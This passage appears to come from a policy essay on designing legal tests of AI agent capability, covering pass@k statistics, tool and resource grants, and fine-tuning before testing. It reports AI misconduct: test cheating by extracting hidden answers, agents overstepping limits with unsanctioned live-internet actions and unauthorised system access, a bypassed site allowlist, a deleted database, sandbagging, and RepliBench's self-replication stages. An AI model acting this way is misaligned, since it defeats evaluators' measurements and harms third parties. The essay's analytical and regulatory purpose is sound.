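Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the pass@k estimate is the share of those choices that contain at least one success. With ten runs and four successes, there are 120 ways to choose three. Twenty of these choices contain only failures and four contain only successes, so pass@3 is about 83% and pass^3 about 3%. Putting the observed 40% straight into the simpler formulas gives 78% and 6%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

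The estimates need at least $k$ runs. The illustrative reference configuration allowed five attempts per task, so a regulator using it could not estimate pass@10 this way.

### Two models that change places

Suppose Model X succeeds half the time on every task, while Model Y always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never succeeds on the rest.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 50% | 60% |
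| At least one success in two | 75% | 60% |
| At least one success in ten | 99.9% | 60% |
| Two successes in two | 25% | 60% |
| Ten successes in ten | 0.1% | 60% |

A law that applied to models scoring at least 80% on pass@10 would cover Model X and exempt Model Y, while a law that set the threshold at 50% on pass^10 would do the reverse. If a model needs only one success per task, X scores higher than Y with as few as two attempts.

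Something similar happens with real models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each attempted every task five times. Opus got full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra got full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. Their average success rates per attempt were close, at 26.6% for Opus and 23.4% for Astra, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss most of the difference.

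A stable average isn't evidence of reliability either. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more from run to run than any other model's, but the differences cancelled out across tasks, so its overall score was the most stable.

METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts on about 67% of all the tasks (pass@10) and in all ten attempts on about 33% (pass^10).

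Calculating pass@10 from an average success rate is therefore a mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with an average success rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The same kind of variation raises GPT-4o's pass^8 score. If it had a 61% chance of success on every retail task, it would have completed only 2% of them eight times in a row.

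Extra attempts don't help with tasks that are beyond a model's ability. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54% on pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) and 31% on pass^3 (success in all three) in one group of 48 tasks. In another group of 18 tasks, it scored zero on both.

### Picking the winner

A high pass@10 is useful to someone who can tell which of the ten results is correct. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the score of an oracle that already knows the unit tests and picks the best sample. Someone who picks one of the ten at random gets a correct result with probability $p$, the same as running the model once.

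An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 samples and used the unit tests to pick one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average token log-probability, a measure of the model's confidence, it solved 44.5%. Most of the benefit of the extra 99 samples therefore came from having the tests.

Majority voting is the usual substitute when there are no tests, but it helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Its pass@10 is 97%, but the more votes you collect, the more likely the wrong answer is to win. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) also warns that voting can make performance worse.

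*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how large the gap can become between producing a correct answer and recognising it. It took up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the final answer was chosen by voting or by a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. These models are old and small, and newer ones may be better at judging their own work, but producing an answer is still different from recognising that it is correct. Voting would be even less useful on an eight-hour programming job, because two agents will almost never write the same program.

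Unit tests are much better than voting, but they sometimes accept wrong results. Iyengar derives a formula for this case. Let $\tau$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct result and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt produces an accepted, correct result with probability $a = \tau p$, and an accepted result of any kind with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$. If the user makes $N$ attempts and picks at random among the accepted results, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

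$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one is correct (pass@10) is 65%, but a user who picks from the accepted results has a 51% chance of getting a correct one. After 100 attempts, pass@100 is almost 100%, but the user's chance levels off at 67% because a third of the results the verifier accepts are wrong.

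Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts do not lower a verifier's false positive rate. They find that when wrong results do harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

The tester nearly always has a good verifier, because scoring requires one. The legal test should therefore account for whether the user would have one too. An attacker often does, because they can see whether a program written to break into a server got in. A shopkeeper who asks for tax advice probably can't pick the right answer out of ten, so pass@10 exaggerates what they can do with the model.

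### When a failure ends the effort

Testers reset the computer after each failed attempt so the model can start again, but failures outside a test can be permanent. An intruder may set off an alarm, or an agent may delete the database it was supposed to repair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

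Suppose each failure ends the effort for good with probability $d$, and otherwise the model can keep trying for as long as it likes. Let $q$ be its chance of eventual success. Either the next attempt succeeds, or it fails without ending the effort and the model is back where it started:

$$q = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

These are the results for a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts:

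| Chance that a failure ends the effort ($d$) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

Even a small risk $d$ of a permanent failure removes much of the advantage of retrying. A model that searches for flaws in its own copy of a program can fail a thousand times without anybody noticing, so $d$ is close to zero and pass@k is a fair measure. If the model attacks a closely monitored hospital network, one mistake may get it locked out, so its success rate on a single attempt is more informative than pass@k.

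Estimating $d$ is difficult because it depends on the defenders at least as much as on the model. A regulator could avoid false precision by allowing ten attempts at tasks that people can retry freely and one attempt at tasks that they mostly can't.

### Several answers within one attempt

A tester who allows only one attempt can still make the test easier to pass by letting the model submit several answers during that attempt. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing the share of attempts in which the first answer was correct with the share in which any answer was correct.

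On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. One likely reason for the large effect on the exam is that the model had no tools, and so no other way to check its answers. But it had no tools on HealthBench either, and feedback made little difference there.

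The 9.3 points depend on a generous scoring rule. The researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was right, even though the model hadn't identified which one. When they scored only the first or the last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often produced a good answer and then dropped it. A small pilot suggested that a language model could pick out the right answer often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

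Feedback also makes guessing easier. A model told that three of four options are wrong can pick the fourth without understanding the question. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason. A legal test would need a similar rule and a limit on submissions far below their 999. On SWE-Bench Pro, models got 90% of the benefit within three or four submissions, and on TerminalBench within five if they had feedback. A limit of five would therefore keep most of the benefit on software tasks while allowing few guesses.

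Published results often leave these details unclear. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 46% didn't specify how many answers a model could submit in an attempt, and 56% didn't give the number of attempts per task.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten that were each a tenth as long, using the largest budget they had tested on each benchmark and averaging over six models:

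| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |

The best of ten short attempts scores highest on every benchmark, but the scores in the last column assume that the tester used an answer key to pick the best attempt. To get the same benefit on HealthBench questions, a patient would have to know which of ten answers a doctor would prefer.

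On the three benchmarks where the model works with tools over many turns, splitting the budget across several attempts helps only a little, and only if the total budget is large. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts began to outperform one long one at a total budget somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain less from splitting. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

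Eight-hour tasks probably favour long attempts even more. Tester B's agent found its solution after 30 million tokens. If B had divided the same 50 million tokens among ten attempts, each would have stopped at 5 million and all ten would have failed. A regulator should therefore first decide how many tokens one attempt needs, then multiply by the number of attempts, even though this makes the test more expensive.

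### 50% and 80% time horizons

A law based on time horizons needs a success rate as well as a number of hours. METR's standard method gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. The other rows in this table are calculated from that figure with the logistic curve from earlier, taking $b = 1$ for illustration:

| Success rate the law requires | Time horizon | Result under an eight-hour threshold |
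|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102 hours | Covered |
| 50% | 11.3 hours | Covered |
| 80% | 2.8 hours | Exempt |
| 90% | 1.3 hours | Exempt |
| 99% | 7 minutes | Exempt |

People use rates near the top of the table. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes fixing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and defining a model's capability as the difficulty at which its success falls to that rate. At the other extreme, METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

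Comparing horizons from different testers can be misleading if you don't check the success rate each one uses. AISI's figure of roughly 14 hours for the strongest models on its cyber tasks is an 80% horizon. With $b = 1$, the same models would have a 50% horizon of about 56 hours. The tasks also differ, so AISI's 14 hours and METR's 11.3 hours are much less comparable than they look.

METR says its 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring a higher success rate mainly delays when models cross the threshold. At the pace of progress AISI estimated, a fourfold gap between the two horizons means a delay of about nine months.

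A model with an 80% horizon may be like Y, which always completes four tasks in five and never completes the fifth. The horizon averages success across tasks of that length, so it doesn't show whether the model is 80% reliable on each one. A legislature that wants reliability on each task needs pass^k.

### Counting the runs in which a model cheats

All these measures assume that the tester can recognise a success, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on that. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing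 the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

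All three estimates are above eight hours, so the clause would probably cover the model however METR scored cheating. But the confidence interval for the lowest estimate extends down to five hours, and if the threshold were 16 hours, the outcome would depend on how METR scored cheating.

When a model copies the answer, closing the loophole and running the task again seems better than counting the run as either a success or a failure. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, because copying doesn't show that it can do eight hours of work. But if such runs count as failures, a model that always takes the shortcut could be exempt even though it is able to do the job honestly. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so the instructions should also list the forbidden shortcuts. On cybersecurity tasks, the regulator should keep a separate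 record of the cheating, because breaking into the test environment is evidence of the skill it is worried about.

Scoring mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a model can't do a task but exploits an undetected loophole in 10% of attempts, it will appear to succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. If the tester instead catches every cheat and counts it as a failure, a model that cheats in 10% of attempts and is otherwise perfect will succeed in all ten attempts (pass^10) only 35% of the time. Each extra submission with feedback also gives the model another chance to probe the verifier.

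### One success or many

People who worry about misuse have a good case for pass@k, since a thief needs only one working attack. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, so 300 attempts would cost about $3,000, which a small criminal group could afford. A law that exempted this model for being unreliable would miss that danger.

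The drawback is that exemptions become expensive. Ten failures in a row are fairly weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since a model with a 25% chance of success would still fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 failures in a row on each task. Few regulators will pay for that on a hundred long tasks, so they would have to run all 300 attempts on only a handful of the most worrying tasks and accept more doubt about the rest.

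The argument for pass^k is based on the word "autonomously". An agent that runs a company's servers for a month without supervision has to get nearly everything right, because nobody is there to discard its failures. If a job has 20 steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a 95% success rate at each step gives it only a 36% chance of finishing. To finish nine times in ten, it needs a 99.5% success rate at each step. METR's Cunningham notes, for the same reason, that an improvement from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%. A patient criminal might do serious harm with a model that succeeds once in ten attempts, but that model could hardly keep itself running on stolen computers for weeks.

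Researchers disagree about how fast reliability is improving. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found only small gains. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of the six benchmarks they analysed. The findings differ partly because the two groups measured different things. To separate consistency from accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues average $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, which gives Model X a score of 0 and Model Y a score of 1. On this measure, a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become less consistent. That is useful to an engineer who wants predictable behaviour, but a legal threshold should register the improvement, as pass^k does.

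There is less evidence about reliability on long jobs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that the tasks in τ-bench take only minutes and that its designers didn't examine how results change with task length. A regulator shouldn't assume that a model with a good pass^8 on customer service requests will be as dependable on an eight-hour job.

A law can use both measures, since they correspond to different dangers. It could require stronger security for a model that completes dangerous tasks at least once in ten attempts, where the likely user could check the results and retry freely. It could separately restrict unsupervised use of a model that completes long tasks ten times out of ten. The regulator would need only one set of tests, because anyone could calculate both scores if it ran each task ten times and published the number of successes for each.

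## Which tools, network access, credentials and resources to grant

Extra attempts don't help an agent whose task needs something the tester has withheld. Tester A's agent couldn't download a missing software library, so it would have got stuck on every attempt. A grant is anything the tester gives an agent besides tokens and time, such as a tool, a network connection, a password or money. The eight-hour clause mentions none of these, though most of them could decide the result.

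### Command line and code execution

With a command line, an agent can read files, install software and run programs. Code execution is narrower and usually means the agent can run short Python programs and read the output. Without either, nearly every eight-hour software task would be impossible. Allowing them poses little risk if the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the tester can wipe afterwards.

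Testers can still disagree about how good the tool should be. In an experiment for AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers spent two weeks improving an agent for cyber tasks by revising its command-line tool, prompts and overall design. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that a less refined version needed. Because the researchers changed all three together, the tool's own contribution is unknown. But a regulation that listed only "a command line" would allow either version, and at that level of success the same token cap would restrict the less refined one much more. The regulation should also state how long a command may run and how much of its output the agent sees.

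### Graphical interfaces and physical work

A graphical interface gives the agent pictures of a screen and lets it click and type, which is the only way it can use many office programs. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. At that ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon on software tasks would have one of 5 to 12 minutes on visual tasks.

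That comparison uses different tasks for each interface, so it doesn't show that an agent gets worse when a tester adds a screen. It also dates from when Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the newest models, and the gap may have narrowed since. The practical problem for a legal test is that the mix of tasks can determine whether the law covers a model. Suppose a model completes 90% of eight-hour software tasks and 10% of eight-hour visual ones, and the law covers models that score at least 60%. The model scores 50% on an even mix and is exempt, but if visual tasks make up only a fifth of the test, it scores 74% and is covered. Reporting a separate score for each interface avoids this problem.

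A tester measuring the most a model can do should offer both interfaces, so that the agent can use whichever works better. If the agent has only the screen, the test partly measures how well it can read a screen.

The clause also doesn't exclude physical work, such as a plumbing job that takes a skilled person eight hours. METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A legislature that means to cover only computer work should specify that in the clause.

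### Web search, and answers found online

Search lets an agent look up facts and read documentation, as any employee would. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured its effect by running Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions without and then with web search. They also checked how often the agent came across a page containing both the question and its answer. The last column is calculated from their counts.

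| Questions | Search off | Search on | Share of questions with the answer found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Search added between 2 and 15 points, and most of that seems to be real help. On MedXpertQA, the score rose by 12 points although the agent found ready-made answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. The gain on MedMCQA is more doubtful, because the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions and then nearly always got them right. If those questions were of average difficulty, copying could explain about 6 of the 15 points. The true share may be a little higher, since the automatic check caught only 83% of the leaked answers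 that people identified on Medbullets.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks of all kinds inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They measure inflation by comparing questions for which the search results pointed to benchmark-related websites with questions for which they didn't, and assume that the two groups are equally hard. That assumption looks doubtful, because on MedMCQA the agent did better on the questions without such results, at 90% against 86%.

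A correction for answers found online that was measured on one agent won't necessarily suit another. In a sample of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of them, while Tongyi DeepResearch did so for fewer than 3 in 100. A regulator that let each developer use its own search tool might therefore give some agents access to the answers.

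These questions would take a doctor minutes, so the figures don't apply to an eight-hour programming job. But the same danger exists there if testers take tasks from public software projects, because an agent may be able to find the finished fix by searching. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated sandboxes, private or freshly generated questions, and logs that show auditors each search and page visit. A regulator could also give every agent the same frozen copy of part of the web, with the answers removed. This would make appeals much easier, since a rerun would use the same pages, but the copy would need regular updates and an agent couldn't use it to send an email or open an account.

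### Accounts, identity and money

An agent with accounts can rent a server, publish code or write to a supplier. Without them, a task that involves any of these steps stops at the first login page. If the tester provides real accounts, other people have to deal with whatever the agent does, and the tester may be breaking the accounts' terms of use.

AISI's RepliBench shows how testers can handle this without releasing an agent. It has 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers, and AISI tracks progress on 11 of them. The evaluations cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and staying there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI, the best model of early 2023 succeeded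 less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The top models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at the last two stages.

AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and warns that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. A real self-replicating system would also have to complete several actions in sequence without anybody noticing. With a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

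A simulated bank or shop leaves much untested. A real bank may ask for a video call, freeze the account a week later or report a suspicious payment to the police. A real cloud provider may notice unusual activity and shut the machines down. The tester can simulate some of these responses, but then the score depends on how strict the tester imagines the bank to be.

Simulation can also make a model look less capable than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them substantially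 in the other. The study measured safe behaviour, not ability, so it is only suggestive here. But a model thatthought a fake bank was a test of its honesty might decline to open the account, and the tester would wrongly record that it was unable to open one.

Giving the agent real money makes the test more realistic but can let it get around other limits in the configuration. An agent with $500 and a payment card could buy access to another model, or rent a machine and run one there, and so exceed its token cap. The regulator has to count such purchases against the inference budget or forbid them.

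### Rented computing power and other people's labour

An agent can't train even a small neural network in reasonable time without suitable chips, so withholding them rules out much of the work that AI researchers do. Granting them raises the cost of the test and makes the score depend on the number of chips, because an agent with 64 chips can try many ideas at once that an agent with one would have to choose between. The regulation should therefore state the type of chip and the hours of use, and the human time for the task should be measured on people with the same hardware.

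An agent could also use its money to hire people. Hiring is a useful skill, and METR points out that most months-long jobs require collaboration, although all of its own tasks are self-contained. But if a programmer charges $100 an hour, an agent with $1,000 could pass an eight-hour task by paying the programmer $800 to do all of it. Freelancers might also not know that they were part of an experiment. A tester could let the agent buy small pieces of help but give it much less money than the whole job would cost.

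### Live access to real systems

Until recently, testers had a fairly strong reason to allow internet access. AISI wanted to test models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting harm. The agents used the connection AISI had given them and did not break out of the sandbox.

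In some of those runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge the intended way. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, although some agents behaved this way even with the right instructions. Internet access is therefore riskier when the tester has left out something the agent needs. Tester A's missing library was harmless in a sealed sandbox, but an agent with internet access and no legitimate way to finish the task might look for an illegitimate one.

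Live internet access also damages the test itself. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left online. Each attempt should start fresh, but resetting the sandbox doesn't remove what earlier agents left on the internet. A tester could no longer treat those runs as independent when calculating pass@10.

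A tester can also grant access without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch of runs that also had a connection, and later widened the search to roughly 481 million. A regulator shouldn't accept a test report's statement as evidence that an agent was offline. It could require testers to try to connect from inside the sandbox before each batch of runs and to record all traffic leaving it.

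Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described less severe cases, some on websites of US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The link-shortening cases matter for the illustrative reference configuration, which had a browser limited to listed sites. If only the browser tool enforces the list, an agent may find a way around it, so the tester should also block other sites at the network level.

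Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the evaluations will stay offline until the company can guarantee control of its agents. The suspension makes Anthropic's results before and after October 2026 hard to compare on any task that benefits from the web. A statute requiring "open internet access" would have forced the company to either break the law or run tests it considered unsafe.

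AISI still allows live internet access, but evaluators must now justify it rather than assume it. AISI is also adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring to its cyber ranges. Requiring a justification seems the right default for a legal test, because many tasks need the internet only to fetch software. A local copy of the usual libraries would have worked just as well for Tester A's agent.

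### Should an agent have to earn its resources?

It is tempting to say that an agent isn't autonomous if somebody else pays its bills. On this view, a test that hands over an account, a budget and a rented machine skips the part where the agent has to get by on its own. Let $r$ be the chance that an agent obtains the resources it needs, and $u$ the chance that it completes the job once it has them. An agent that must earn its resources succeeds with probability

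$$r \times u,$$

which can't be higher than $u$. If $r$ is 50% and $u$ is 80%, the agent succeeds 80% of the time with resources in hand and 40% of the time without. A pass on the second test is more impressive, and it is better evidence about a model that has escaped its developer and has nobody to support it.

But a harder test exempts more models. With a 60% threshold, the law would exempt this agent if the test required it to earn its own resources, even though a criminal could just give it a credit card. When testing for misuse, the tester should supply whatever resources the likely user would.

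$r$ also depends heavily on other people's defences. If banks tightened their identity checks next year, a model could drop below the threshold without any change in its abilities. And because an AI system has no legal identity, an agent that passes a real identity check unaided has presumably deceived somebody. A live test would therefore reward fraud against a real institution, so the tester would have to simulate the check and accept that the simulation won't fully match a real one.

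Requiring an agent to earn its resources isn't always the stricter condition either. The formula assumes that both agents end up with the same amount. An agent that can raise $5,000 for computing power might do better than one that receives $100 and isn't allowed to seek more. A test that requires agents to earn money therefore needs a limit on the amount too.

The regulator can avoid most of this argument by measuring $r$ and $u$ separately. RepliBench already divides self-replication into stages, so a tester can see where a model fails. AISI similarly varies how much information it gives the model in its tests of plasmid design, a routine task in genetic engineering. In an easy version, the model gets the database keys for the DNA sequences it needs, and in a hard version it has to work out which sequences to look for. A law could base duties about misuse on $u$, and duties about models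 operating without anyone's support on both figures. Multiplying them gives only a rough estimate, since an agent that struggles to obtain a server may also struggle to run one.

### Three ways to write the grants into a rule

A fixed list of tools is the simplest option and suits a reference configuration. The regulator names each tool and gives everyone the same copy of the web. If the list omits a tool, a capable model can fail the test and be exempted, so testers should be able to report the missing tool and rerun the task with it.

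The regulator could instead allow the tools any customer can buy. This rule would keep up with the market without new regulations, and it would settle whose tools count, which Annex XIII of the EU AI Act leaves open. The tools would change often, though, and many work only on the live internet. Testing there is less dangerous if the tester leaves the product's ordinary safeguards on. AISI switched off the developers' filters for its July runs, and the models in Anthropic's four cyber cases also ran without the safeguards of released models. But with safeguards on, a refusal can hide an ability that somebody with the weights could use.

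If the grants were arranged in tiers, the regulator could begin with the safe ones and add others only where a task requires them. The entries in this table are invented.

| Tier | Grants | Network | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command line, code execution, local copies of common libraries | None | The model can do self-contained computer work |
| 2 | Tier 1 plus a graphical interface, search and specialist software | Frozen copy of part of the web | It can also find the information it needs |
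| 3 | Tier 2 plus simulated accounts, simulated money and a fixed allowance of chips | Simulated services | It can obtain and manage resources in a simplified setting |
| 4 | Tier 3 plus real accounts and a small sum of real money | Live, approved sites only, with monitoring that can stop a run | It can do so when real people and companies respond |

Tiers look like the best of these options, as long as the law specifies which tier applies to which duty. The eight-hour clause could use tier 2, since most of the tasks are software jobs that an employee would do with a computer and a search engine. A model that fails in tier 1 shouldn't be exempt from the clause on that basis alone, because it may only have lacked a manual. But a pass in tier 1 should count even if the model fails in tier 2, where extra tools could distract it.

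Tier 4 is the hard case because it exposes strangers to part of the test's risk, but without it the regulator has only simplified evidence about whether a model could support itself in the world. A regulator could reserve tier 4 for models that have already passed tier 3, require a written reason for each live connection, and use businesses that have agreed in advance to deal with an agent. A bank that knows a test is under way may be more alert than usual, but it will have consented to the risk.

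## Whether to allow fine-tuning before the test

Unlike giving a model tools, accounts or money, fine-tuning changes its weights. A tester who allows it therefore has to ask whether the model that passes is still the one the developer submitted.

Testers can fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect demonstrations from somebody who can do the task and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to reproduce them, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and testers adjust the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise success, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds.

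Tester A tested the model as shipped, and B first trained it on a few hundred worked examples. A law that simply permits "fine-tuning" would allow B to do any of these:

| Kind of training | Example | Does it reveal an ability or create one? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Reward the model for answering requests it normally declines | Almost always reveals |
| Fixing format and tool-use errors | Teach it to send a number where a tool expects one | Mostly reveals |
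| Training on similar tasks | Show it other eight-hour programming jobs | Could do either |
| Training on the test tasks | Show it solutions to the test itself | Creates one, or only teaches it the answers |

### Refusals and clumsy errors

OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before releasing it in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a test of graduate-level science. The training included no science lessons, so it seems unlikely to have created an ability.

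A tester can also avoid this training by counting refusals as correct answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this on 60 questions about practical biology, where the company's warning level is 80%. GPT-5.4 had scored 65% on the same questions when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as successes, so the scoring rule alone put it above the warning level. Like counting any failed run as a success, this can overstate the model's ability, so it is better to remove the model's refusals and run the task.

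Format errors can be just as damaging. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that a model sometimes sent text to a tool that required a number, then repeated the mistake until its context window was full. A customer's engineer would fix that quickly, so a tester should too. The training examples should come from unrelated tasks, because examples of correct tool use can easily also show the model how to solve the test problem.

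### How many examples it takes to recover a hidden ability

The early evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately handicapped. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to work normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

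On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of a locked model's hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others. Reinforcement learning often worked but was less reliable. It made little progress on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely found a right answer.

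Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt elicits it. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that contains a French dictionary supplies the skill. Demonstrations can also supply the skill. One example probably can't teach a model to program, but 10,000 might.

These were small models, and a password is an artificial way to hide an ability. In a toy experiment, unlocking models that had learned the password behaviour from the start of training took two to four times as much data.

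*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, refusal removal and supervised fine-tuning on password-locked models. It found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test "sandbagging". A model that sandbags can wrongly get an exemption, and fine-tuning is one of the few remedies. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy in a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team built five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team had to find those two, and classified only one of the five models correctly before it was allowed to train them.

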